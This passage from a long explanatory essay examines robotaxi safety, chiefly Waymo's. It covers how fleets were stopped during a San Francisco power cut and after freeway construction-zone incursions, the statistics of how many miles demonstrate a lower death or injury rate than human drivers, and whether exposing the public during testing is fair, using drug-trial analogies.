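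Now suppose each car meets a signal it is unsure about after every two minutes of driving. The agents can still answer only 140 requests a minute, so each of the 829 cars gets an answer on average once every 829 ÷ 140 ≈ 5.9 minutes. It drives for two of those minutes and stands still for almost four, including the time an agent spends on its request. The cars drive no worse than before, but most of them are stationary at any moment.

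Emergency dispatchers trying to report the stationary cars also had to wait. According to the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency, they called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Firefighters arriving at the electrical substation fire that had caused the power cut had to move a Waymo to make room for other crews. Another Waymo blocked an ambulance dispatched at 5:14 pm. Staff called the company at 5:28 and 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.

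The city tried another method near a fire on Grant Avenue, sending the companies messages at 5:32 and 5:37 that asked them to keep their cars out of the area. A Waymo blocked one of the fire crews anyway, and a dispatcher was still on hold at 5:53.

Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm, more than three and a half hours after firefighters were called to the substation. The city received most reports of problem cars between 6 and 8 pm, after the suspension. A company can stop taking bookings at once, but its cars still have to drive somewhere to park, often through the same traffic.

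The city counted 42 reported incidents involving driverless vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It admits that its records can't separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut. Seven of the reports described Waymos blocking public transport, and one transit vehicle was 41 minutes late. The true number was probably higher, since staff had more urgent work than filling in reports. Waymo has detailed records of where and how long its cars stopped, but it claimed they were confidential, so the city couldn't check how many cars stopped near hospitals or fire stations.

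Axios reported in *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks. Several companies told Markey's office that a car that can't reach its remote centre in time will enter a minimal risk condition, typically by pulling off the road. This works for one car with free kerb space beside it, but if hundreds lose contact at once, they may not all find somewhere to pull over. Tandon and colleagues describe a smaller case from 2023, when about ten robotaxis stopped at once in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach and could not clear the road.

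Stanford CIS notes that some robotaxis were blocking others during the power cut. To clear such a jam, someone may have to move particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote workers treat every car as a separate case.

### Taking a fleet off the freeway

The operator and the regulator can stop far more cars than any police officer, but they need to know there is a reason to. Waymo's freeway service shows how hard it can be to know this.

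Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and eventually offered them in five of its 13 operating areas. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the five as the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Problems began in Phoenix, where Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars got information about closures and responded to them.

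On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes that were closed for ongoing construction. Waymo said its software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. On 8 June its safety board decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. Waymo owned all of them, so it could install new software without asking customers to visit a garage. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards, and made the car slow down when it might be in one. Waymo also gave its remote workers more ways to help a car that had entered a zone.

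Cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, and every affected vehicle capable of driverless operation had the software by 29 June. Passengers returned in late July, starting in Phoenix, as Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* reported. Waymo said it would resume across its whole service area, "including areas with construction", according to Gizmodo.

Waymos still entered closed roads after the fix. On 5 November, three drove into a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from carrying passengers or testing without a driver on the state's freeways from 11 November. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), a department spokesperson blamed "recurring incursions" into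 places where people were working, which continued despite the corrections after May.

The order became public on 17 November. It applies only in California, but Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other markets while it reviewed how its cars performed there. The order was still in force on 19 November, when Popa reported that, according to Waymo, nobody was hurt and nothing was hit in the recent encounters on Route 101.

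The lack of injuries is weak evidence of safety. The three cars that entered a closed road on one night probably did so for the same reason, and a fleet with identical software can repeat a mistake many times before anyone understands it. Road workers also bear this risk without getting a ride in return, and they have little protection from a car at freeway speed.

Stopping a fleet can also do harm. Some passengers will make the same trips on surface streets, where they meet more junctions, cyclists and pedestrians. Others will go by freeway with a human driver, who may be less safe than the robotaxi in ordinary traffic. A ban could therefore protect road workers and still raise the total number of injuries. The regulator had good reason to act after a repair had failed, but it would be a mistake to assume that every pause is harmless.

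### Were the means missing, or the authority?

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, tried to find out what usually prevents people from stopping harmful AI systems. Two language models from different laboratories independently coded about 1,400 reported incidents, using a protocol Perez had fixed in advance. Perez kept 1,213 incidents for analysis and found no stop in about 80% of them.

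In cases where a stop had been possible but nobody made one, the analysis found that legal authority or a suitable institution was usually missing if the harm was informational, economic or societal. If the harm was physical, the technical capacity to stop the system was usually missing.

The 80% figure is not the chance that a dangerous system will keep running. Incidents get reported because something went wrong, so a collection of them leaves out many occasions when somebody stopped a system in time. The coders also had to judge what might have happened, which is often hard to tell from an accident report. Fixing the protocol in advance makes it harder to adjust the rules to suit a preferred conclusion, and using two models guards against errors specific to one. But models that learned from similar text may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The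 physical harms also include many that have nothing to do with cars.

The finding fits the Austin case well, because the police officer had the right to clear the street but needed a way to move the car. It also fits the Cruise crash, because nobody nearby had a control that could have stopped the car in the few seconds it dragged the pedestrian.

It fits the freeway case less well. Waymo had the technical means to keep its cars off freeways, and did so the day after the seven entries in May. California had the authority to issue an order. But between July and November, neither had evidence that the repair was inadequate. Perez's theory allows for this, because it treats the evidence that should trigger a stop separately from who may order one and how.

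Perez also examined forty laws and other instruments on AI governance from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements on stopping, and none fully specified how to coordinate a stop or when the system could restart. California's order does set a condition for restarting, requiring Waymo to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The condition is sensible but vague, since it is unclear whether a car that responds correctly to 99 construction zones and drives into the hundredth would meet it.

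### Making stops safer

Some of the fixes are straightforward. After the power cut, Waymo began updating its whole fleet with information about regional outages so that the cars would cross dark signals more decisively. If the cars no longer requested confirmation at those signals, most of the queue in the example above would disappear. But this works because every car faces the same problem. After an earthquake, one car might face a fallen wall, another a gas leak and a third a crowd in the road, and a single update could not cover them all.

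A larger remote staff would help in that situation, but a company is unlikely to keep hundreds of people on standby for an earthquake. Remote staff also can't help if the network is down. Philip Koopman, the automated vehicle specialist who criticised Waymo's account of the Santa Monica crash, argued after the power cut that regulators should demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake (*Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Insurance Journal, 2025).

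San Francisco has similarly asked the state to make companies write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets, test them in exercises with local agencies, and disclose where and for how long their cars stop. Exercises would be particularly useful for testing the hotline, because they could expose unanswered calls before a real emergency leaves an ambulance waiting. They would be less useful for predicting what a thousand cars will do after a disaster nobody has rehearsed.

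Companies could also send their own crews to remove cars. Waymo and city officials agreed at a hearing that they had relied too much on first responders for this, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority reported. Company crews would leave firefighters free for their own work, but the crews have to travel through the same jam. During the power cut, 27 minutes after their first call, dispatchers were still asking when Waymo's field team would reach the blocked ambulance. So police and firefighters will still need a quick way to move a car themselves. Waymo says it has trained more than 25,000 first responders, and researchers at the Texas A&M Transportation Institute have developed a guide for them. Training is easier to apply if every company's cars work the same way.

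Tandon and colleagues put more hope in cars that can respond to people, and recommend research on recognising uniforms and gestures, following spoken instructions, and accepting remote guidance or remote driving when the car is stuck. A car that responded to a firefighter's wave would save the crew a telephone call. But it would also have to distinguish firefighters from pranksters, and ignoring a firefighter or obeying a prankster could be dangerous. Markey's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving unsafe. Such a delay may be tolerable when a car is moving out of an ambulance's way at walking pace, but not when it is driving through traffic.

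*Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (Tsipursky, 2026) proposes including such situations in the federal performance standards that NHTSA is developing. Manufacturers would have to show what their vehicle does when a police officer contradicts a signal or when its confidence drops. Regulators would know which actions a remote worker can authorise and how the company logs them. These tests seem worthwhile, especially because crash statistics don't count an ambulance that arrives late after a car blocks its way.

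Driverless cars will still sometimes lose contact with everyone who could advise them. The most useful ability then is to get out of the lane without help. A Cruise car tried to do this in 2023 while a person was underneath it, so a company that relies on this ability should first have to show that its cars can detect a person underneath them.

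## How many miles would prove that a driverless vehicle is safe?

The most direct way to find out whether a driverless vehicle is safe is to let it drive and count its crashes. The number of miles required depends mainly on how rare the crashes are. Injuries are common enough that a large fleet can show within weeks whether it has fewer of them than human drivers would, but deaths are so rare that the same comparison takes years.

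By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles with no human driver or safety supervisor in the vehicle. This record shows they have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on city streets in the same areas. It suggests they have fewer fatal crashes too, but doesn't quite prove it.

### Where 275 million miles comes from

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), calculates how far a driverless fleet would have to travel without a death to show that its death rate was below a chosen limit.

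Suppose a car's death rate is *R* per mile. The chance that it drives one mile without a death is 1 − *R*, and the chance that it drives *n* miles without one is (1 − *R*)ⁿ. Because *R* is tiny, this is almost exactly exp(−*Rn*). A tester who wants to claim with confidence *C* that the true rate is below *R* has to make the test hard for a car whose rate is exactly *R*. Such a car should pass with a probability of no more than 1 − *C*, so

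exp(−*Rn*) ≤ 1 − *C*

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

*n* ≥ −ln(1 − *C*) / *R*

In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is lower, a driverless fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death (−ln(0.05) ÷ 0.0000000109, where −ln(0.05) is about 3). Average human drivers would have about three deaths over that distance, with about a one-in-twenty chance of having none.

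The 95% confidence level is a convention. The car industry sometimes uses 50% for components, which would reduce the distance to 64 million miles, while 99% would raise it to 422 million. The human death rate that a fleet must beat also changes. Kalra and Paddock note that the American rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Better vehicle designs explain much of that fall, and they thought such improvements could continue. But according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the rate has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014. Because a higher human death rate is easier to beat, a fleet would need only 224 million miles at the 2022 rate of 1.34.

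When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by themselves. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Waymo's fleet now covers that distance in about 16 months.

### Why one death raises the requirement

The rule assumes that nobody dies. At the average human rate, 275 million miles produce no deaths 5% of the time, but they produce no more than one death 20% of the time. An average car is therefore much more likely to pass a test that allows one death, and the tester has to make the test longer to compensate. If *m* is the number of deaths expected at the limit, *Rn*, then a fleet with *k* deaths needs enough miles that

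exp(−*m*) × (1 + *m* + *m*²/2 + … + *m*ᵏ/*k*!) ≤ 0.05

With one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. With two it is 578 million, and with three it is 711 million.

Passing this test shows that the fleet's rate is below the limit, but not how far below. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet must drive to measure its rate or to show a modest improvement. All distances in the table are for 95% confidence.

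| Aim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is below the human one, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure a rate like the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that the rate is lower, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

With the mileage in the bottom row, the fleet would have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A 50% chance of detecting a lower death rate would require about 5 billion miles. If the fleet were only 5% safer, it would need 215 billion miles, which would take Waymo about a thousand years at its present pace.

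Kalra and Paddock's conclusion that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" was right about the test fleets of 2016, but the largest distances apply to cars only slightly safer than human drivers. Suppose a fleet's true death rate is a fifth of the human one. It would average about 1.3 deaths over 578 million miles, with an 87% chance of no more than two, which is few enough to pass. At four million miles a week, Waymo will reach that distance around the end of 2027.

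### What Waymo's record shows about injuries

Waymo publishes its mileage and crashes for Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It takes the crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA and counts them regardless of who was at fault. The human benchmark is the crash rate expected of human drivers over the same distance. Waymo calculates it from state crash and mileage records for the same counties, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most.

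| Crashes to June 2026 | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | About 1,024 | About 183 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | About 437 | About 80 | 82% fewer |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% fewer |

Luck cannot explain these differences. Three crashes is a small number, but if the benchmark is right, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction in serious crashes is about 85% to 99%. The reduction in injury crashes is more than four times the 20% that Kalra and Paddock used in their example, so Waymo needed far fewer than 161 million miles to show it.

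The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared with the benchmark's prediction of 404, and 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169. Rear-end crashes now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, probably because good driving does less to prevent someone else from hitting a car from behind.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) had earlier found similar results with the same method in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, which divided crashes over 56.7 million miles into 11 types. Boing Boing (2025) reported that, compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions.

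### Do other methods agree?

Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re counted liability claims instead of crashes. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's vehicles had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Compared only with drivers of recent models, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%. People usually claim against the party they blame, so these figures reflect fault better than a count of all crashes does. An earlier study with Swiss Re had found no injury claims in 3.8 million miles, so a short record can make a company's vehicles look safer than they are.

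The most independent test comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 federal reports on automated vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. They removed duplicates, crashes on private land and events such as running over small debris, which left 736 crashes. Many of these were tiny scrapes that a human driver would never report, so the researchers read each description and, ignoring damage to expensive sensors, judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police.

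They put 22% of the crashes in the "yes" or "maybe" category. Driverless Waymos had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles on surface streets in the same urban areas, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human one, but that figure is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles, a distance over which human drivers would have had 1.9. With so few crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to almost four times that rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin, and the company reports 84% fewer injury crashes there.

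Small numbers also explain why two findings about Waymo's crashes with cyclists seem to disagree. Teoh and colleagues found a rate 19% above the human rate, but they based it on only three crashes. Waymo's later count of nine injury crashes, against 65 expected, is much better evidence.

Most other companies do not publish their driverless mileage, so nobody outside them can calculate a crash rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) avoided this problem by comparing the types of crashes that driverless cars and human drivers have. A language model sorted the federal crash reports into the types that NHTSA uses for a national sample of human crashes. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. The share of single-vehicle crashes was also much smaller. In the more severe rear-end crashes, other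 vehicles hit the driverless car about eight times as often as it hit them.

One would expect that pattern from cautious cars driving among less cautious people. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, a review of 78 injury or airbag crashes between August 2025 and March 2026, makes the same point in its title. But the mix of crash types cannot show how often cars crash. A fleet with twice the human crash rate could have the same mix as a very safe one.

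### Could the comparison be misleading?

**The data come from Waymo.** The company has an interest in the result, and Cruise failed to report its 2023 pedestrian crash fully to NHTSA. However, federal law requires the crash reports, states collect the data on human drivers, and anyone can download Waymo's figures and repeat its calculations, although they still have to trust Waymo's mileage count. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) quotes Carol Flannagan, a University of Michigan researcher, who thinks the fleet has now driven enough for direct comparisons and that consistent results across cities strengthen them.

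The written descriptions deserve more suspicion because the companies write them. Jang found 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. The language model identified only seven of these crashes from the descriptions. The descriptions also often omitted injuries or police involvement that the company had recorded elsewhere on the form.

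This could have misled the IIHS researchers too. They noted police involvement in 16% of the crashes that they had judged too minor to report. If the same share of Waymo's 308 minor driverless crashes belonged in the count, it would add about 49 crashes, and Waymo's rate would be 44% below the human rate instead of 68%. This adjustment may be too harsh on Waymo, since police may attend a crash with a driverless car that they would otherwise ignore.

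**Human drivers don't report every crash.** NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes. Waymo allows for this by raising the human injury crash rate from about 2.56 to 3.77 per million miles. Without the correction, its cars would still have 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Airbag deployment is unambiguous, and Waymo's cars have 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deploys, without any correction.

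**The human benchmark may be too easy to beat.** In *From the road* and its later data, Waymo uses human crash rates weighted towards the streets where its cars drive, which gives 6.71 injury crashes per million miles for San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues found only 1.27 for the wider urban area, which includes Oakland and quieter places. Under-reporting explains part of this fivefold gap, and the rest comes mostly from location. Waymo's own rate in San Francisco, 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, is 90% below its benchmark but only 47% below Teoh and colleagues' figure. Dense streets are the fairer comparison for cars that mostly drive on them, but the size of the reduction depends on how well Waymo's weighting works.

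The mileage used to calculate a benchmark can also be wrong. The federal estimate of driving in the San Francisco area rose by 29% in one year, which Teoh and colleagues suspect may be an error or a change in reporting. Crash rates also depend on what counts as a crash. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, compared human ride-hail drivers with supervised and driverless cars in San Francisco, using sources that include minor contacts. The rates for these groups ranged from about 14 to 64 crashes per million miles, far above the 2.4 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers in the IIHS data.

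A more basic complaint is that average drivers include drunk, tired and distracted ones. Waymo answers that the average is the right benchmark for measuring how its cars change current road safety. That is fair, but sober, attentive drivers learn less from it about whether the car is safer than they are. There is no good count of the miles such people drive.

**Waymo may have driven on easy roads.** Its comparison covers cities with hardly any snow and leaves out freeways. It also cannot adjust for time of day, which may make Waymo look worse, since robotaxis work late at night, when crash rates are generally higher. Leaving out freeways matters more. In November, California's regulator barred Waymo from them over an "imminent hazard" (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). Hundreds of millions of miles on surface streets had given little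 indication of how the cars would behave in freeway construction zones.

**The comparison leaves out some harmful crashes.** Understanding AI describes a driver who entered a freeway, tried to get around a Waymo and hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. The comparison excludes this crash because it happened on a freeway. It would also exclude a similar crash on a city street if nothing touched the Waymo, because police records of human crashes leave out untouched vehicles too.

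**Many of the cars are empty, so they have nobody inside to injure.** Nearly half of the driverless Waymos in the crashes that IIHS counted had no occupants. Of those crashes, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% when somebody was inside. Jang attributes about 42% of the difference in severity between automated and human crashes to empty cars. But empty cars cannot explain fewer injured pedestrians or fewer airbag deployments, since airbags deploy whether or not a passenger is there.

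These problems make the 82% figure less certain, but none comes close to reversing the result. In one comparison that is harsh on Waymo, its rate for all injury crashes, including minor ones, is still 55% below the uncorrected IIHS rate for human drivers across its cities. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reported that David Harkey, the president of IIHS, concluded that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". He added that the federal data system was not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

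### What can be concluded about deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Reyes Law, a law firm, counts three fatal crashes involving Waymo vehicles up to August 2026. One was a multi-vehicle collision in San Francisco on 19 January 2025, which NBC Bay Area called the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. Another happened in Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025. The third was in Dallas, and Alvarez (2026) reported in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* that the robotaxi was not to blame. Reyes Law found no record establishing that a Waymo caused any of the deaths.

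The Dallas crash happened after June and outside the five areas in Waymo's data, so the 271 million miles include two fatal crashes. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, average American drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance, so Waymo's record looks like almost no improvement.

But the national figure counts deaths, while Waymo's counts its vehicles' fatal crashes. When two cars collide and one person dies, there is one death, but two vehicles have been in a fatal crash. Waymo's two crashes should therefore be compared with the number of human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes. Teoh and colleagues list 4,895 such vehicles over 222 billion miles on surface streets in the areas they studied. At that rate, about six human-driven vehicles would have been in fatal crashes over 271 million miles.

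If Waymo's true death rate were the same as the human rate, it would have two or fewer deaths by luck about 6% of the time, which narrowly misses the usual 5% standard. Another approach is to count only deaths that the driverless car caused, of which there may have been none. The human benchmark would then have to fall too, since many drivers in fatal crashes did nothing wrong. If it fell by half, to three deaths, the chance of having none by luck would be 5%, the same as the standard.

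The figure of six is also uncertain. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. If Waymo's cars do more of their driving than humans do on slow streets, where crashes kill fewer people, the expected number should be lower than six. It falls further if the comparison excludes crashes involving drunk, distracted or tired drivers. Kalra and Paddock cite figures showing that alcohol played a part in 41% of fatal crashes, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%. If these did not overlap, removing them all would reduce six to about three, and the difference between two crashes and three is too small to prove anything.

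Waymo's reduction in fatal crashes is probably smaller than its 95% reduction in serious injuries. If fatal crashes had also fallen by 95%, Waymo would have expected about 0.3 of them, and the chance of two or more would be only about 4%, yet it has had two. The reduction may be smaller because a careful car can do little about another driver's reckless speed. But with only two crashes, one more or one fewer would change this estimate considerably.

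### When the software changes during the count

Waymo adds together all its driverless miles, including those driven by software it has since replaced. Its safety record therefore covers several versions of the software, not just the one that drives passengers today. If the software has improved, the combined record understates how safe the cars are now, but it could also hide a recent update that made them less safe.

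If a new software release had twice the usual rate of injury crashes over its first 16 million miles, about four weeks of driving, the overall rate would rise only from 0.67 to about 0.71 per million miles. The reported reduction relative to human drivers would fall from 82% to 81%. Waymo argues that dividing the record into smaller pieces would leave too few crashes in each. That is true of deaths and serious injuries. Over 16 million miles, human drivers would have about 60 injury crashes, but only three or four serious ones and most likely no fatal ones. The company could therefore test each release for injury crashes within weeks, but not for deaths.

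The published totals allow a rough version of this test. Subtracting Waymo's March figures from its June figures leaves around 160 expected injury crashes for the spring quarter and about 30 actual ones. Allowing for rounding, the reduction was between about 80% and 85%, much the same as in earlier periods. The cars did not become much less safe for any sustained period that spring, although one bad week might not show up in a quarterly average.

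The formulas assume that crashes happen independently, as they roughly do when thousands of people drive. But driverless cars share software, so a faulty update can give every car the same weakness overnight, as when seven Waymos drove into closed freeway lanes on one day in May. A good record is therefore less reassuring about the next month than the same number of human miles would be.

### Companies with far fewer miles

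At the average human rate, the 3.3 million unsupervised miles that Tesla's robotaxis had driven by October would produce 0.04 deaths, so an average driver would have a 96% chance of causing none. The chance of causing no serious injuries, using Waymo's benchmark, would be about 50%. The absence of deaths over this mileage is therefore weak evidence that a company's vehicles are safe.

This distance could be long enough to show a difference in injury crashes, because human drivers would have had about 12 over the same distance on Waymo's streets, and a fleet as safe as Waymo's would have about two. To make that comparison, outsiders would need the company's mileage for each city and complete crash reports.

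Waymo's record doesn't show that another company's driverless cars are safe. Chen and Shladover found that driverless Cruise cars in San Francisco crashed more often per mile than driverless Waymos did, although both companies had permission to carry passengers there. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 crashes of driverless Cruise cars serious enough to report, but could not calculate a rate without Cruise's mileage.

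### How to count evidence from before the first mile

Kalra and Paddock's rule requires 275 million miles without a death, however carefully the car was tested beforehand. Engineers will normally have other evidence about the car's safety before they remove the driver, for example from simulations and test tracks. Conservative Bayesian inference is a method for giving this evidence some weight without giving it too much.

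In ordinary Bayesian inference, the tester starts with a probability for every possible death rate and updates them all as the miles accumulate. Nobody can honestly state so many probabilities about a new car. In the conservative version, the tester states only the probability θ that the car's death rate is no higher than some very low rate ε, and otherwise makes the assumptions least favourable to the car.

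Let *R* again be the rate that the tester wants the car to beat. If the car is good, the least favourable assumption is that its rate is exactly ε. If it is not good, the worst case is that its rate is just above *R*, because a slightly unsafe car is harder to expose than a terrible one. After *n* miles without a death, the probability that the car beats *R* is at least

θ exp(−ε*n*) / [θ exp(−ε*n*) + (1 − θ) exp(−*Rn*)]

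To reach a probability *C*, the car needs

*n* = ln[*C*(1 − θ) / ((1 − *C*)θ)] / (*R* − ε)

Suppose *R* is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and ε is a tenth of that. The table shows how far the car must drive without a death for the tester to be 95% sure it is safer than human drivers.

| Confidence before driving that the rate is a tenth of the human one or lower | Miles needed without a death |
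|---|---|
| 50% | 300 million |
| 80% | 159 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 95% | None |

Good earlier evidence can greatly reduce the number of test miles needed. But a tester who starts out only 50% confident needs slightly more than 275 million miles, because the calculation now includes that doubt. At the bottom of the table, the tester has already assumed what the driving was supposed to test. A company with a financial interest in a high θ should not choose it alone, and the evidence for it has to come from simulations and a safety case that others can examine.

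A death is ten times as likely if the car's rate is *R* as if it is ε, so it divides the odds in the car's favour by ten. A tester who began 80% confident would then need about 394 million miles instead of 159 million. A stricter version of this calculation would require still more evidence, because the single starting probability also covers the possibility that the car's rate is zero, which a death rules out.

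The same method can carry confidence from one software release to the next. Suppose a tester is 95% sure that the old release had at most a tenth of the human death rate, and 90% sure that the update preserved this. Multiplying the two gives about 86% confidence for the new release. Returning to 95% confidence that the new release is safer than human drivers would take about 119 million miles without a death, or seven months of driving for Waymo's whole fleet. A company that updates its software every few weeks will replace each release before driving that far, so its confidence about deaths has to come mainly from its reasons for thinking that each update does no harm.

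## Is it fair to expose the public before safety is proved?

A company can test a driverless car in simulations and on private tracks, but it can only measure how often the car crashes in real traffic by driving it on public roads. Other road users therefore become part of the test. Cyclists and road crews near the car have not agreed to take part, unlike passengers, who choose to ride and accept the company's terms.

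In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside official crossings, Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking, and the safety driver wasn't watching the road. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, note that this death came well before one would be expected from human fatality rates.

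In *Safety requirements vs. crashing ethically*, Lundgren (2020) discusses the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's proposal that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, though other considerations can override it. The right can't be absolute, because every human driver would violate it on every trip. Nobody asks pedestrians to consent to human drivers, and the law lets those drivers go faster than would be safest. But the public does object to danger that serves no good purpose. *When human beings are like drunk robots* cites the strong support for drink-driving laws as evidence.

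Individual consent is therefore too strict a standard for any kind of traffic. It seems more useful to ask whether the people exposed have good reason to accept the risk. That depends on how the risk compares with the one they already face, and on whether somebody independent is ready to stop the trial if it goes badly. Medical researchers have long dealt with both questions.

### Two analogies with drug trials

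In *AI vs. Human Drivers* (December 2025), the security technologist Bruce Schneier contrasted two arguments that compare driverless cars to new drugs but reach opposite conclusions.

Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, wrote in The New York Times that researchers sometimes end a trial early because the treatment works so well that it would be unethical to keep giving anyone a placebo. He thought Waymo's safety data called for a similar response. More than 39,000 Americans had died in crashes the year before, so withholding driverless cars means more people die.

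The other argument comes from Bishop and Seiberth's *Driving Intelligence: The Green Book* (2026). One of them wrote that if a drug trial had led to as many deaths as driverless cars have, somebody would surely have halted it and investigated. A drug company can't excuse deaths in a cancer trial by saying that people would have died of cancer anyway.

Several of Schneier's readers pointed out that this misdescribes how trials work. Patients die in many cancer trials, and the researchers compare deaths among those who got the drug with deaths in a control group, which measures how many would have died anyway. Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes by June 2026. About six human-driven vehicles would have been in fatal crashes over the same distance, and no monitoring committee would stop a trial on those numbers.

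Researchers sometimes stop a trial without waiting for a comparison with a control group. In 2006, six healthy men in a London trial suffered organ failure within hours of taking a new drug, and the trial ended at once. Healthy young men almost never suffer organ failure, so the cause was clear without a control group. California had similar grounds to suspend Cruise after one crash in 2023, in which one of the company's robotaxis dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street.

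Bishop and Seiberth are also right that drug companies face controls that carmakers mostly escape. A drug trial needs advance approval, a written protocol and the consent of its participants, and it doesn't normally expose bystanders to the drug.

Slotkin's analogy has a better statistical basis, at least for injuries. Researchers who check their results repeatedly will sometimes see a large benefit by luck, so they stop a trial early only if the evidence is very strong. One common rule requires a difference that luck would produce less than once in a thousand trials. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would easily meet that standard, but its record on deaths would not.

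But a drug trial that ends early supports only the drug tested, and only for patients like those who took it. Waymo's results are therefore weak evidence about the safety of Tesla's cars, or of Waymo's own cars on an icy freeway. Trials also normally assign patients to the drug at random, whereas Waymo chose the streets where its cars drove.

Slotkin has since made a more careful case. In May 2026 he and the cardiologist Eric Topol published an open letter, signed at first by 18 other clinicians, which asked governments to replace "unwarranted regulatory barriers" with rules that encourage driverless cars where the data support them. The letter also called for standard federal reporting by every company. Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* (2026) noted that its main evidence, a study of 56.7 million miles, was the work of Waymo employees. Slotkin said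 that neither organiser was paid for the advocacy or had a financial interest in a driverless car company. Researchers in Toronto who analysed federal and Waymo data also saw "tremendous potential" to prevent injuries, but wanted regulation and oversight, according to the University of Toronto's *Will self-driving cars slash traffic injuries?*

### A control group and a stopping rule

A state could create a better control group by letting robotaxis into similar cities one at a time, in random order, and comparing injuries in the cities that had them with injuries in those still waiting. It would count everyone hurt on the roads, including people in crashes that a robotaxi caused without being hit. The comparison would also show whether robotaxis add traffic or draw people away from buses, which a crash rate per mile doesn't measure. Companies would dislike the random order, and so might the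 mayors of the cities that waited longest.

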